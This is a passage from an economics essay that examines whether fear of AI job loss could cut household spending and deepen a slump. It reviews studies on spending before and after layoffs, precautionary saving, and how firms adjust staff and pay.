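The 75.4% would strongly support premise 2 if respondents had been told that the loss was permanent, but they had to decide for themselves whether it would continue. The survey's question about a gain, which *Subjective Uncertainty and the Marginal Propensity to Consume* (Koşar and Melcangi, 2026) reproduces in full, doesn't say how long the extra income would last. Liberty Street Economics describes the loss simply as an unanticipated drop in year-ahead income. *HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026), which uses the survey in a set of tests, describes both changes as permanent, but the prompt in those tests mentions only an unexpected change next year.

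The 75% figure is close to the 77% in Kaplan and Violante's simulation of lasting income changes, and far above anything Blundell and colleagues found for temporary ones, even among the poorest families. So many respondents may have assumed the loss would last, or they may have overestimated how much they would cut back.

The gap between responses to gains and losses is surprising in either case under the permanent income hypothesis, which predicts the same response in both directions. Borrowing limits could explain some of the gap, since a household that has no savings and can't borrow can save a gain but has to cut spending after a loss. They probably don't explain all of it, because respondents with higher incomes, who are less likely to be short of cash, reported only modestly smaller cuts. People may also think of a fall in income as lasting and a rise as temporary, though the survey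 doesn't test this.

Koşar and Melcangi studied answers given from 2015 to 2023 to the question about gains. On average, employed respondents said they would spend 17% of the extra income, but 47.7% said they would spend none of it, and the answers had surprisingly little to do with how wealthy people were. Hypothetical answers like these deserve some trust, because Koşar and Melcangi cite several studies in which what people said they would do with extra money, or had done with it, roughly matched their actual spending. However, that evidence is mostly about gains such as tax rebates, so the 75% for losses is less secure.

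The asymmetry also affects how well benefits work. A worker might lose $100 in pay and receive $50 in benefits. If the worker thinks of this as a $50 loss, the survey averages imply a spending cut of about $38. If the worker reacts to the lost pay and the benefit separately, as a loss and a gain, the implied cut is about $67. The survey doesn't show which reaction is more realistic.

### How much larger is the response to a lasting loss?

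In the study by Blundell and colleagues, the average family's spending responded about 12 times as much to a permanent income shock as to a transitory one. For the poorest fifth, it responded about three times as much. The ratio for the average family is imprecise because the transitory response is so close to zero that small errors change the ratio a lot. If the transitory response were at the top of its confidence interval, about 14%, the ratio would be below five.

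For aggregate demand, the difference between the spending responses to lasting and temporary income losses is more useful than their ratio, because it measures how much more people cut spending when they expect a loss to last. For a family that spends all its income, the difference averages about 59 cents per dollar lost, and 56 cents among the poorest fifth. Borrowing limits make poorer families cut spending more after both kinds of loss, so they reduce the ratio much more than the difference.

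Premise 2 therefore holds up well for losses of ordinary size. It is weakest for college graduates, for whom the difference is about 39 cents. They also do much of the white-collar work that disappears in the Citrini scenario. Losing a whole career could well produce a larger response, but estimates based on ordinary income changes cannot show that. Spending around actual layoffs is a more direct test.

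These estimates can replace the made-up MPCs in the earlier example of a worker who loses $100 in wages and receives $50 in temporary benefits. For a family in the poorest fifth, the benefits add about $14 of spending whether the wage loss is temporary or permanent. That offsets half of the $29 spending cut from a temporary loss, but only a sixth of the $85 cut from a permanent one. Benefits that the family expected to last as long as the loss would offset half of the cut in both cases.

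## What people spend before and after losing a job

Layoffs test premise 2 more directly than ordinary changes in pay do. A worker first learns that the job is at risk, then loses it, may run out of unemployment benefits, and eventually settles into a new job or stays out of work. Economists have tracked household spending through each of these stages, and much of it doesn't look carefully planned.

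### What a fully forward-looking household would do

Under the permanent income hypothesis, a household that can save and borrow freely changes its spending only when it learns something new about its future income. Suppose a layoff would reduce the pay of the 45-year-old earning $80,000 by 20% until retirement, and that the worker would respond to such a pay cut by spending about $10,300 less a year. On learning that the chance of a layoff is 50%, the worker cuts spending by about $5,150 a year. If the layoff comes, spending falls by another $5,150, and if the risk passes, spending goes back up. A worker who knew a year ahead that the layoff was certain would make the entire cut then, and none on the last day of work.

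The end of unemployment benefits is even easier to foresee, since workers can find out at the start how long the payments last. Spending would fall gradually as months passed without a job offer, but it would not drop suddenly when the payments stopped. Once the worker had a new job, spending would change only if the pay was better or worse than expected.

### Before the layoff

Workers seem to cut back a little before they lose their jobs. Hendren (2017), in *Knowledge of Future Job Loss and Implications for Unemployment Insurance*, followed the food spending of 9,557 American household heads, some of whom later became unemployed. Between two years and one year before becoming unemployed, while they still had jobs, this group's food spending fell by 2.7% compared with everyone else's. Their income had not fallen, so they probably cut back because they saw a risk of losing their jobs. When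 they became unemployed, their food spending fell by another 7 to 8%.

In earlier years, Hendren found only small, statistically insignificant falls in food spending. Newer data cover total spending, but only every second year. Total spending fell by 3.6% between four and two years before unemployment, just short of statistical significance, and by about 12% at unemployment.

The early cut in food spending is large given how little workers know at that point. Hendren estimates that workers get about 80% of the information about a coming job loss in the last year before it, and only 10% in the year before that. If 10% of the information reduces food spending by 2.7%, all of it would reduce spending by about 27%, far more than the 8 to 13% that Hendren derives from the fall in spending when workers become unemployed. But the 2.7% estimate is imprecise, and the low end of its confidence interval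 would imply a total close to 8 to 13%.

Families also prepare by earning more. Hendren used a second survey, which asked workers over 50 how likely they were to lose their job within a year. Partners of workers who put the chance above 50% were about two percentage points more likely to have started paid work than partners of workers who put it at zero. On average, only 3.9% of partners started paid work. The link was just as strong among workers who kept their jobs, so families seem to act on the fear of a layoff even when they don't lose the job.

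If people adjust in advance, a layoff they expected should reduce their spending less than one that surprised them. Stephens (2003), in *Job Loss Expectations, Realizations, and Household Consumption Behavior*, found little evidence of this. Job loss significantly reduced household consumption, and having expected it did not clearly soften the fall. Penrose and La Cava (2021), in *Job Loss, Subjective Expectations and Household Spending*, reached a similar result with an Australian survey:

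| Type of spending | Fall at unemployment, if the worker had seen no risk | Fall at unemployment, if the worker had been certain of it |
|---|---|---|
| Groceries | 5% | 8% |
| Meals out | 36% | 28% |
| All spending | 5% | 7% |

None of the differences between the two groups is statistically significant. If people planned with full foresight, spending by the workers who had been certain of losing their jobs would not have fallen at all. The results for groceries and meals out make that unlikely, but the margin of error for total spending is too wide to rule it out.

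These tests may understate how far people plan ahead, because survey answers are a poor guide to the risk of losing a job. Older workers in Hendren's survey put their chance of losing their job within the year at 15.7% on average, but only 3.1% lost it. Those who answered 100% were only about eight percentage points more likely to lose their job than similar workers who answered zero. If many of these answers are careless guesses, the people who "expected" a layoff were nearly as surprised as everyone else, and would have cut their spending when it came even if they had planned perfectly. The same problem is a reason to be wary of the 20% average chance that US workers gave of losing a job to generative AI.

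Before losing a job, people may cut spending partly by postponing large purchases. Penrose and La Cava found that Australians who kept their jobs spent about 4% less in total if they had been certain of losing them than if they had seen no risk, but found no such effect on groceries or meals out. In *Job Loss Expectations, Durable Consumption and Household Finances*, Pettinicchi and Vellekoop found that workers who thought a layoff more likely bought cheaper cars and were less likely to buy new ones.

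### At the layoff

In *Consumer Spending During Unemployment* (2019), Ganong and Noel used bank records to follow about 182,000 US households that received unemployment benefits between 2014 and 2016. The households' spending on nondurables fell by 6% at the start of unemployment.

Spending could fall this way because households have less cash that month or because they expect to earn less for years. To separate the two, Ganong and Noel compared 20 states where benefits replaced different shares of household income. Each extra dollar of benefits raised monthly spending on nondurables by 27 cents. Household income had fallen by $470 a month, so at that rate the missing cash would explain $127 of the $158 fall in spending. The remaining $31 covers everything else, including any response to lower long-run earnings, and could be anything from zero to about $95 given the margin of error on the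 27 cents. This weakens the case for premise 2, that people cut spending mainly because they expect the loss to last.

In *How Do Households Respond to Job Loss?*, Andersen, Jensen and colleagues (2023) linked records from Denmark's largest bank to government data on pay and benefits. For every $100 of income that households lost over the two years after a job loss, they covered about $50 by drawing on savings or saving less, and cut their spending by about $30. Roughly $10 came from other people and miscellaneous income, $5 from partners earning more and $5 from slower debt repayment. Households that started with few liquid assets cut spending much more.

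A 30% cut is much larger than the permanent income formula predicts for a temporary loss and much smaller than it predicts for a permanent one. It is about what the formula predicts for a 45-year-old whose loss shrinks by 10% a year. But a mix of households that spend all their income and households with ample savings could produce the same average, so the figure does not show how long Danes expected their losses to last. Danish unemployment benefits can last two years, so most of these households probably had some support throughout.

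When workers in the Brazilian state of São Paulo were laid off from formal jobs, their spending rose by about 35%, then fell over the following months to 14% below what it would have been without the layoff. Gerard and Naritomi (2021) report this in *Job Displacement Insurance and (the Lack of) Consumption-Smoothing*. They matched employment records to shopping receipts that carried the buyer's ID number, then compared spending around 77,892 layoffs with the spending of workers who kept their jobs. Laid-off workers received severance pay and could empty a compulsory savings account, which together came to almost five months' wages on average. Most could also claim several months of unemployment benefits.

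A forward-looking worker would have saved much of the lump sum for the months of lower income. Workers fired for misconduct, who got no lump sum or benefits, cut their spending sharply and kept it low, so the money does seem to explain why the others spent more. Free time does not seem to explain it, because people who found another job immediately also spent more. The receipts leave out rent and services, but spending rose on food and other nondurables as well as on large purchases.

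### When benefits run out

In most of the states that Ganong and Noel studied, unemployment benefits lasted six months. Spending on nondurables fell by less than 1% a month while people received them, then by 12% in the month after they ended. That drop was larger than all the earlier ones combined. Spending fell by 16% on groceries and by 15% at drugstores, so households were not just putting off bills. In Florida, where benefits lasted four months, the drop came after four months.

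A household can avoid such a drop without borrowing. At the average rates in Ganong and Noel's data, a household that brought in $5,000 a month before the job loss would have $4,150 a month during the benefit period and $2,700 afterward, mostly from a partner's pay and other sources. If it expected a year of unemployment and had no savings, it could put aside $725 in each of the first six months and spend $3,425 every month of the year. Because it might find work sooner, it would be sensible to save less at first and let its spending fall gradually. The households in the data instead drew down their savings, by an average of $1,389 by the time benefits ended.

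For this reason, limits on borrowing cannot explain the drop, although they explain many other cases where spending follows income. Free time cannot explain it either, because it doesn't change when benefits end. A more serious objection is that reaching the last payment without a job is bad news. About 19% of those still unemployed found work in the second-to-last month and 26% did in the final month, so failing to find work in the final month was a worse sign than failing earlier. But Ganong and Noel calculated that the rise in the job-finding rate would have to be more than twice as large to account for the fall in spending. They also found that over-optimism about finding work could not explain it.

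The data fit a model in which about a quarter of people are strongly present-biased, meaning that they value spending now so much more than spending at any later date that they keep putting off saving. These people searched less hard for work, so by the last month of benefits they made up a third of those still unemployed. The rest behaved roughly as the theory predicts and cut back gradually. The 12% drop is therefore evidence that not everyone plans ahead, but it is compatible with most people doing so.

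The Brazilian evidence gives less support to the idea that workers plan ahead. Gerard and Naritomi found that laid-off workers' spending on nondurables stayed flat until the last benefit payment and then fell by 8 to 13%, even though the workers had received enough cash at the layoff to last well past that date. A model in which everyone has the same moderate present bias fitted the data well. If the workers had been a mixture of very impatient and patient people, those who found jobs quickly should have had different spending patterns from those who didn't, but Gerard and Naritomi saw no such difference. Failing to save may therefore be a common habit rather than the problem of a distinct minority. Many workers seem to know this about themselves. In a small survey of people applying for benefits in São Paulo, most said they would not want all the money at once, and many of them said they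 needed to control their spending.

### Settling into new work or none

Spending does not recover after the initial drop. In Hendren's data, the average household's food spending fell with unemployment and then barely changed over the next four years. In Brazil, spending a year after the layoff was down 17% among workers who still had no formal job and 14% among all laid-off workers. The gap is small given that the wider group included workers with new formal jobs, though informal work, which the employment records miss, probably helped those without formal jobs keep spending.

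A lasting fall in spending after a job loss cannot show whether people were looking ahead. Displaced workers often earn less for many years, so their spending would stay lower whether they planned around expected future income or simply spent what they had.

Savings also stay lower for years after a job loss. *Wealth and consumption after job displacement* cites a study by Stevens and Moulton, which found that older American workers still had 8 to 13% less wealth seven or more years after losing a job. Households that use savings to keep up their spending have less left for retirement or another layoff. If AI forced the same people out of work repeatedly, they would presumably cut their spending more each time.

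### Would workers cut back years before AI reaches them?

In the Citrini scenario, professionals cut their spending while they still have jobs. A worker with perfect foresight would do so. If the 45-year-old on $80,000 saw a 20% chance of never earning again, the permanent income formula implies they would immediately cut spending by about $10,300 a year, or 13% of pay, the same amount as if a 20% pay cut were certain. If they instead saw a 20% chance of a 20% pay cut until retirement, they would cut spending by about $2,100 a year, or under 3% of pay.

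The observed responses are smaller. Australians who were certain they would lose their job, but kept it, spent about 4% less. If the response is proportional to the perceived risk, a 20% chance of job loss would reduce spending by only 0.8%, or about 1.6% at the top of the margin of error. Workers who keep their jobs would cut spending by 3%, as in the arithmetic example at the start, only if their perceived risk rose by about 75 percentage points on average. And if many people do not save for a loss of benefits that they know is a few months away, they seem unlikely to start saving for a job loss that may come in five years or never.

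These workers would still have to cut their spending eventually. If they don't cut back before the layoff, they reach it with less in the bank, and demand falls later and more steeply. Households that spend according to the cash they have would also spend their unemployment benefits in an AI slump, whether or not they thought their careers were over, so benefits would hold up demand better at first than premise 2 suggests. But if the jobs had gone for good, far more people than in ordinary times would still be out of work when the payments ended, and they would then cut back sharply.

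How well these findings apply to AI job loss depends partly on what the unemployed expect. Most people in these studies could expect to work again, and unemployed Australians typically underestimated how long it would take. Someone sure they would never work again would have much more reason to cut spending as soon as they were laid off, or before. The majority in Ganong and Noel's model who plan ahead might react strongly to that belief, but these data include no layoffs that would test this.

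Workers exposed to AI also tend to have higher pay and more savings than the typical recipient of unemployment benefits, who had only around $4,100 in liquid assets in the US data. Savings delay the fall in spending, as they did in Denmark, and could delay it by a year or more in a well-off household. It is less clear whether these workers would plan better. Brazilian workers quickly spent nearly five months' wages, but an employer and the state had set that money aside for them. Professionals who built up their own savings have already shown that they can postpone spending, so they are the group most likely to cut back early if they come to believe that they will soon lose their earning power.

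## When fear of job loss raises saving, and when it does not

Premise 3 is that workers save more when they fear losing their jobs. The permanent income formula already explains part of this increase, because it gives the amount workers will set aside when they expect to earn less on average. Economists also expect uncertainty about future income to make people save more than the expected loss alone would, and they call this extra saving precautionary saving.

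### Saving for a loss and saving for a risk

Suppose a household lives for two periods, earns 100 today and can save at zero interest. Economists often assume that its satisfaction from spending *c* is the logarithm of *c*. An extra dollar is then worth 1/*c* to the household, or twice as much when it spends 50 as when it spends 100. The household does best when an extra dollar is worth as much today as it will be, on average, tomorrow.

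If the household will certainly earn 80 tomorrow, it saves 10 and spends 90 in both periods. Now suppose that it will earn 90 with probability 0.8 and 40 with probability 0.2. The average is still 80, but if the household saved only 10, it would spend either 100 or 50 tomorrow. A dollar would then be worth 0.8/100 + 0.2/50 = 0.012 on average tomorrow, against 1/90, or about 0.011, today. It should therefore save more, until

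1/(100 − *s*) = 0.8/(90 + *s*) + 0.2/(40 + *s*).

The solution is *s* ≈ 13.2. The household saves 10 because it expects to earn less and another 3.2 because it doesn't know how much less.

The worker saves extra because the value of another dollar, 1/*c*, rises steeply as spending gets low. Having to live on 50 makes a dollar much more valuable, while living on 100 makes it only a little less valuable, so the bad outcome raises the average value more than the good outcome lowers it. The permanent income formula leaves this out, so it understates how a worker who plans ahead responds to a 20% chance of never earning again.

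A household that is certain to earn 40 tomorrow saves 30, which is far more, but none of it is precautionary. It knows exactly what it will need and has no worse outcome to guard against. The same calculation for other probabilities gives:

| Chance of earning 40 rather than 90 | Saving for the expected loss | Precautionary saving | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 20% | 10 | 3.2 | 13.2 |
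| 40% | 15 | 3.8 | 18.8 |
| 80% | 25 | 1.9 | 26.9 |
| 100% | 30 | 0 | 30 |

As workers become more certain that they will lose their jobs, their precautionary saving rises and then falls to zero, but their total saving rises throughout. Aggregate demand depends on total saving, so Premise 3 could hold even among workers who are convinced that AI will take their jobs, provided they have the money to save and act on what they believe.

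Average saving also depends on how fear is spread across the workforce. US workers put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20% on average, but around half put it below 5%. If half of all households saw no risk and the other half saw a 40% risk, they would save 11.9 on average, with most of the saving done by the half that saw a risk. If every household saw a 20% risk, they would save 13.2. These amounts are not forecasts, since real workers have decades over which to spread a loss and may already have savings, but the pattern should still hold.

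### Does uncertainty really make people spend less?

Bad news and uncertainty usually come together, so it is hard to tell which one people are reacting to. Coibion, Georgarakos and colleagues (2024) separated the two with an experiment in *The Effect of Macroeconomic Uncertainty on Household Spending*. In September 2020 they added questions to a European Central Bank survey of about 10,000 households in the six largest euro area countries. They assigned the households to groups at random. They told one group that forecasters expected the economy to grow by 5.6% in 2021, and another that the most optimistic and most pessimistic forecasts were 4.8 percentage points apart. They gave a third group both facts and told a control group nothing.

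People who were told only about the gap between forecasts barely changed how much growth they expected, but most became more certain of it, because the gap was narrower than the one between their own best and worst cases, which had averaged 9.5 points. The researchers later asked everyone what they had spent in the months since.

A one-percentage-point rise in a household's uncertainty about growth, roughly the typical difference between households, reduced its monthly spending by 3.4% within a month, with its average growth forecast held constant. Spending was still 3.1% lower four months later. People working in riskier sectors reacted most, and more uncertain households were less likely to buy package holidays and luxury goods. The true effect in the first month could be anything from about 0.1% to 6.8%, and the later estimate falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

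This is good evidence that uncertainty itself affects spending, but the uncertainty was about the whole economy's growth. That could affect spending in other ways besides making workers doubt their own jobs, so the 3% can't be converted into a response to the risk of losing a job to AI.

Comparing the savings of people in safe and risky jobs understates the effect of job risk, because cautious people, who tend to save more anyway, also tend to choose safe jobs. Fuchs-Schündeln and Schündeln (2005), in *Precautionary Savings and Self-Selection*, avoided this bias by studying the German civil service, whose jobs are unusually secure. Reunification in 1990 reassigned income risks among East Germans, who had not chosen their occupations with those risks in mind. This let the researchers separate the effect of risk from the effect of who had chosen which job. They found that cautious people's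 preference for low-risk occupations significantly reduces the country's total precautionary wealth.

AI might similarly change which occupations are risky. People who became accountants because the career seemed safe are probably more cautious than the average worker. If so, past comparisons between occupations understate how much they would save if they came to think it was unsafe.

Fuchs-Schündeln (2008), in *The Response of Household Saving to the Large Shock of German Reunification*, found that East Germans saved a larger share of their income than West Germans after reunification. The gap was widest among those who had been oldest in 1990, and it narrowed over time. She reproduced all three patterns with a model of saving over a lifetime in which the precautionary motive was essential. The narrowing is relevant to AI because it suggests that people save heavily until they have built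 up a reserve and then save less. But reunification changed almost everything about East Germans' economic lives, so it is weak evidence of how large the response to one kind of risk would be.

American evidence on occupational risk is less favourable to premise 3. *Impact of Occupational Unemployment Risk on Household Spending*, a Boston Fed paper, used two national surveys to test whether workers spent less when unemployment risk in their occupation rose. It found no significant effect on spending on groceries, restaurants, recreation or discretionary items, even during the Great Recession, when unemployment rose steeply in some occupations. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a limited effect.

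This result is a problem for the premise because AI would also threaten some occupations much more than others. One explanation is that workers judge their risk by national unemployment or by how their own employer is doing, and pay little attention to their occupation. They may pay more attention to AI's effect on their occupation, because AI gets far more publicity. Even so, Hartley and colleagues found that workers in occupations more exposed to AI put their chance of losing their job to it at 21%, only modestly higher than the 16% reported by workers in less exposed occupations.

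### What workers worried about AI do with their money

Studies of AI fears and saving have produced conflicting results. In *Threats of AI?*, Lee, Martin and Nguyen-Thi surveyed workers in Luxembourg and found that those who saw more risk from AI and other advanced technologies saved more in voluntary pension plans. People who typically hold less stable jobs accounted for most of the effect. Anxious people might both fear technology and save a lot, which would produce the same pattern even if the fear had no effect on saving. To address this, Lee and colleagues used instrumental variables, a method that uses only the differences in fear traceable to an outside factor. It works if that factor affects saving only through fear.

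The American result looks like the opposite. *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations* (Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler, 2026) uses the same Boston Fed survey that showed fear of AI job loss doubling to about 10% of workers. In December 2024, 11% of workers agreed that they would save a smaller share of their pay in the coming year than in the current one. A year later, 21% agreed. Workers who feared losing their job to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely to agree than those who did not, after accounting for income, other personal characteristics and whether they had already cut their saving rate in 2024.

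That average combines two very different years. In 2024, worried workers were roughly 15 percentage points more likely than others to expect a lower saving rate. By 2025 the difference was only about 5 points, because other workers had become more likely to expect a lower rate while the worried group had not. The 2024 figure is uncertain, though, because the survey covers around 1,300 people and only 5% of workers were worried that year, so the worried group had at most about 65 members.

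An experiment would settle the question better, and Aoki, Park and colleagues (2025) came close to running one in *Expecting Job Replacement by GenAI*. In May and June 2024, they told full-time workers in the United States and Japan that a well-known study estimated that generative AI could replace either 14% or 47% of current jobs, choosing the figure at random for each person. When asked again what share of jobs AI would replace within ten years, 46% of Americans and 59% of Japanese gave the same answer as before. On average, hearing 47% instead of 14% raised the answer by only about two percentage points in the United States and four in Japan.

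These small shifts still had effects. Americans who came to expect more replacement also expected weaker short-term demand for their own job, and Japanese workers became more willing to use AI at work. The experiment shows that information can change beliefs about AI and jobs, but Aoki and colleagues did not ask what people would spend or save. The belief they shifted was also about jobs in society as a whole, which people worry about far more than their own jobs.

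*Does artificial intelligence improve or reduce the level of regional savings?* found that saving in Chinese cities between 2008 and 2020 rose with AI up to a point, then fell as AI increased further. The data end before ChatGPT came out, and a comparison of cities cannot show whether the people who saved were the ones who feared losing their jobs. Lu and Ma (2026), in *AI and Human Capital Accumulation*, built a model in which AI leads households in middle-skill work to save as a precaution, which limits the rise in wealth inequality. In a version where AI also makes high-skill jobs harder to qualify for, the households that train and save more are mainly high-skill ones. The model assumes that households are forward-looking, so its results are not evidence that real households behave this way.

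### Why the results conflict

Tight budgets are the most natural explanation for the American result, since people cannot save if they already need all their income to cover current prices. Chapleau and colleagues found some support for this. In 2025, 41% of workers said they could no longer afford everything they had bought the year before. Of these, 35% expected to save a smaller share of their earnings, compared with 11% of the rest.

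But the link between AI fears and lower expected saving weakened only slightly when the researchers accounted for affordability. The two problems also seemed to compound each other. Compared with workers who had neither, those who could afford less but did not fear AI were 13 percentage points more likely to expect a lower saving rate, and the figure was nearly double for those with both problems. Tight budgets therefore explain part of the result at most. They also don't easily explain the result in Luxembourg, where the effect on saving came mainly from the kind of workers who would usually have less to spare.

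Another possibility is that worried workers expect their income to fall. Someone who expects to be out of work next year will also expect to save less then, or to draw on savings. The household in the two-period example saves 13.2 today and plans to spend it tomorrow, so it would tell the Boston Fed that it expects to save a lower share of its earnings next year. Workers can therefore agree with the survey statement while saving heavily as a precaution this year.

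The pattern by age fits this explanation. Worried workers over 45 were 21 percentage points more likely than younger workers who weren't worried to expect a lower saving rate, and older workers tend to lose the most pay when they have to change jobs. But the explanation works best for people who expect to lose their job within months. Someone who sees a small risk some years off should plan to keep saving next year. The survey didn't record how much people were already saving, so it can't separate workers who have built up a reserve from those with nothing left to save.

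The studies also measure saving differently. The Boston Fed researchers define the saving rate as the share of income that people save "rather than invest or spend", whereas economists normally count investing as saving because it isn't spending. A worker who moved $100 a month from a savings account to a pension plan without changing their spending could therefore count as saving more in the Luxembourg study and less in the American one. Pension plans are also poorly suited to covering unemployment, since savers usually can't withdraw the money until they retire. People who pay into one out of fear of technology may instead be saving for an expected loss, in the form of lower lifetime earnings and a smaller pension.

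The American question also has a simpler gap, because it counts people who expect to save less but not people who expect to save more. If 30 out of 100 worried workers plan to lower their saving rate by two percentage points and 40 plan to raise it by two points, the group's average saving rate would rise, even though an unusually large number expect to save less.

The American answers are plans, which people may not carry out. Many laid-off workers in Brazil and the United States failed to save even for a drop in income they could see coming, and workers' spending cuts before a layoff came to only a few percent.

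The wording of the American question and the different measures of saving seem the most important of these explanations, because either could produce opposite results from households that behaved the same way. The two studies may therefore not conflict. But there is very little direct evidence that fear of AI reduces spending, and nobody has yet published the obvious test of matching people's answers about AI to their own bank records. The case for premise 3 relies mostly on how people respond to other kinds of uncertainty, and it supports a small effect better than a large one.

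### How fear can spread

A small effect could still grow if fear of job loss reinforces itself. Workers who worry about their jobs spend less, so firms sell less and hire fewer people. Jobs then become harder to find, which gives the remaining workers more reason to worry. Ravn and Sterk model this loop in *Job Uncertainty and Deep Recessions* (2017). In their model, workers cannot fully insure themselves against unemployment, firms are slow to change their prices, and the unemployed take time to find work. If firms changed prices quickly, the loop would be much weaker, because prices and interest rates would adjust until other people bought what the worried workers did not.

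Den Haan, Rendahl and Riegler described a related mechanism in *Unemployment (Fears) and Deflationary Spirals* (2018). In their model, workers who fear unemployment hold more money and buy less, which pushes prices down. Wages don't fall as quickly, so each worker costs more relative to the firm's prices, and firms hire less.

How far such a loop would go depends on how much layoffs increase fear. In a simple model, workers are the only buyers, firms cut jobs in proportion to lost sales, and people who lose their jobs halve their spending. A loss of 1% of jobs then reduces spending by 0.5%, which leads firms to cut another 0.5% of jobs, and so on until 2% of jobs are gone. Fear among those still employed would reduce spending further. Australians who were certain they would lose their jobs but kept them spent about 4% less, so if the response is proportional to perceived risk, each extra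 percentage point of perceived risk reduces spending by 0.04%.

| Rise in perceived risk for each 1% of jobs lost | Total jobs lost after an initial 1% |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0% |
| 1 point | 2.2% |
| 5 points | 3.3% |
| 12.5 points or more | The losses never settle |

So if workers' fears rose only in line with actual job losses, fear would add little. Fears would have to rise many times more than job losses before the loop became dangerous. (Half as much overreaction would be enough if the Australian response were at the top of its margin of error.) The loop would also stop well short of the bottom row if the central bank cut interest rates or firms kept staff while sales were weak.

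Fear of AI has so far grown faster than AI layoffs, and Hartley and colleagues think this is because workers learn what AI can do by using it at work. If so, fear could start a slump before AI had replaced many people. But it might do less to deepen one, because fear that comes from using AI need not rise with each round of layoffs. Fear could start to rise with layoffs if they confirmed what workers already suspected, but there is no data yet on how strong that link would be.

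### How insurance weakens the loop

Suppose the household in the two-period example can buy insurance that costs 5 if things go well and pays out 20 if they go badly. Its income tomorrow is then 85 or 60, still 80 on average, and it saves about 10.7 instead of 13.2. Precautionary saving falls from 3.2 to 0.7, while the 10 it saves for the expected loss stays the same.

Unemployment insurance can therefore support demand even among people who never claim it. The unemployed spend their benefits, and people who still have work can spend more because they have less to fear from losing their jobs.

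Engen and Gruber (2001), in *Unemployment Insurance and Precautionary Saving*, looked for this effect in the United States, where benefits differ from state to state. They compared households' financial assets with the replacement rate, the share of lost earnings that benefits would cover. They estimated that halving the replacement rate would lead the average worker to hold 14% ($241) more in financial assets. The effect was larger for workers with a higher risk of unemployment and smaller for older workers, as the theory predicts. In an earlier version of the paper, they calculated that unemployment insurance displaces up to half of what people would otherwise save for a typical spell of unemployment.

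The direction of the effect supports the theory, but the amount is small. A worker needs to save the extra $241 only once and can then go back to spending as before. If everyone saved it in the same few months, demand would fall noticeably but briefly.

Benefits that last six months reassure people much less if they fear losing their earnings for good. Suppose the household's insurance were only a tenth as generous, costing 0.5 if things went well and paying 2 if they went badly. The household would then save about 12.8, and about nine tenths of its precautionary saving would remain. We can learn little from the US estimates about how much people would save if they feared a lasting loss, because unemployment insurance was never meant to cover one. Insurance that paid out for as long as earnings stayed low would reassure people more. It could not remove the saving of workers who are already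 certain of the loss, because they have no uncertainty to insure. Paying them money would raise their spending only by making them less poor.

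## How firms adjust pay, staffing and investment

Like a worker who has lost a job, an employer whose sales drop has to judge how long the loss will last. That judgment affects whether it keeps its staff and goes ahead with a new shop or machine. Premise 4 is that when demand weakens, firms keep automating but cut their other investment.

### When it pays to keep a worker

Economists call the expenses of hiring, training and dismissing workers adjustment costs. Suppose a worker costs a firm $6,000 a month and normally brings in the same amount. If sales fall and the worker brings in only $2,000, the firm loses $4,000 a month by keeping them. Dismissing them costs $5,000 in severance pay, and if business recovers, recruiting and training a replacement costs another $15,000.

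| How long sales stay low | Cost of keeping the worker | Cost of dismissing the worker |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $12,000 | $20,000 |
| 12 months | $48,000 | $20,000 |
| Permanently | Grows every month | $5,000 |

The firm keeps the worker through the short slump and dismisses them in the other cases. A permanent fall in sales makes dismissal more attractive because keeping the worker would lose money every month indefinitely, and the firm never has to pay for a replacement.

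Usually the firm doesn't know whether sales will recover. Suppose they will recover after three months with probability *q*, and otherwise never. Dismissing the worker now costs $5,000 + $15,000*q* on average. Waiting three months, and dismissing only if sales haven't recovered, costs $12,000 + $5,000(1 − *q*). Waiting is cheaper if *q* is above 0.6, so a firm that becomes somewhat more pessimistic may start laying people off even though its sales are no worse.

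Adjustment costs can also stop a firm from hiring for work that AI cannot yet do. If a firm spends $15,000 to recruit and train an employee who would bring in $1,000 a month more than they cost, it needs 15 months to recover the money. If it expects AI to take over the work after a year, it would lose $3,000 on the hire, plus $5,000 in severance, even though it could use the worker today. This gives it no reason to dismiss workers it has already trained, because it has already spent that money on them.

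Carlsson, Messina and Nordström Skans (2014), in *Firm-level shocks and labor adjustments*, studied how Swedish manufacturers responded to lasting and temporary changes between 1990 and 2002. Data on each firm's prices let them separate changes in demand for its products from changes in how efficiently it made them. A typical lasting change in demand, about 16%, changed employment by about 6%, mostly within a year. Temporary changes had much smaller effects, most of them too small to distinguish from zero.

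When demand fell permanently, firms shrank mainly by letting more people go, including many who had worked there for years. They kept recruiting while they shrank, rather than relying more on hiring freezes. These firms lost customers while the rest of the economy carried on as usual, so their former workers had other employers to turn to.

Carlsson and colleagues found that lasting gains in efficiency barely changed employment. That is mildly reassuring about AI, but the gains they modelled made labour, machines and materials all more productive. A technology that replaces labour could have a very different effect.

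### How far firms protect pay

Firms also shield their workers' pay from bad years. Guiso, Pistaferri and Schivardi (2005), in *Insurance within the Firm*, matched the accounts of Italian companies with their employees' social security records for 1982 to 1994. They measured each firm's performance by its value added, the value of its output minus what it pays other firms for materials and services. When value added fell permanently by 10%, the pay of workers who stayed at the firm fell by about 0.7%, or roughly €90 a year for an average earner. After a temporary 10% fall, their pay fell by only 0.05%, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

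A firm can accept lower profits for a year, but it might go bankrupt if it propped up wages indefinitely. Even so, 0.7% is a small cut. Guiso and Pistaferri (2019) reviewed studies of many Western countries in *The insurance role of the firm* and concluded that firms give workers large but incomplete protection. In an ordinary slump this helps to stabilise demand, because shareholders take most of the loss and probably spend less of each extra dollar than workers do.

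Such protection would do little for someone who loses their work to AI. The Italian estimates cover only people who kept their jobs, and they measure setbacks to the whole firm. A translation agency that replaces its translators with AI may become more profitable, and it has no obvious reason to insure them against becoming replaceable.

### Paying firms to keep staff

Short-time work schemes subsidise firms that cut their employees' hours instead of dismissing them. The government replaces much of the pay the workers lose. Italy's main scheme replaces about 80% of the lost pay, up to a cap, and charges the firm only 3 to 4.5% of the subsidy.

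In *Subsidizing Labor Hoarding in Recessions* (2022), Giupponi and Landais compared Italian firms that could use this scheme after the 2008 financial crisis with similar firms excluded by eligibility rules from the 1970s. The scheme reduced hours per employee by 40% and raised the number of employees by a similar proportion. It saved jobs while the money lasted, usually a year.

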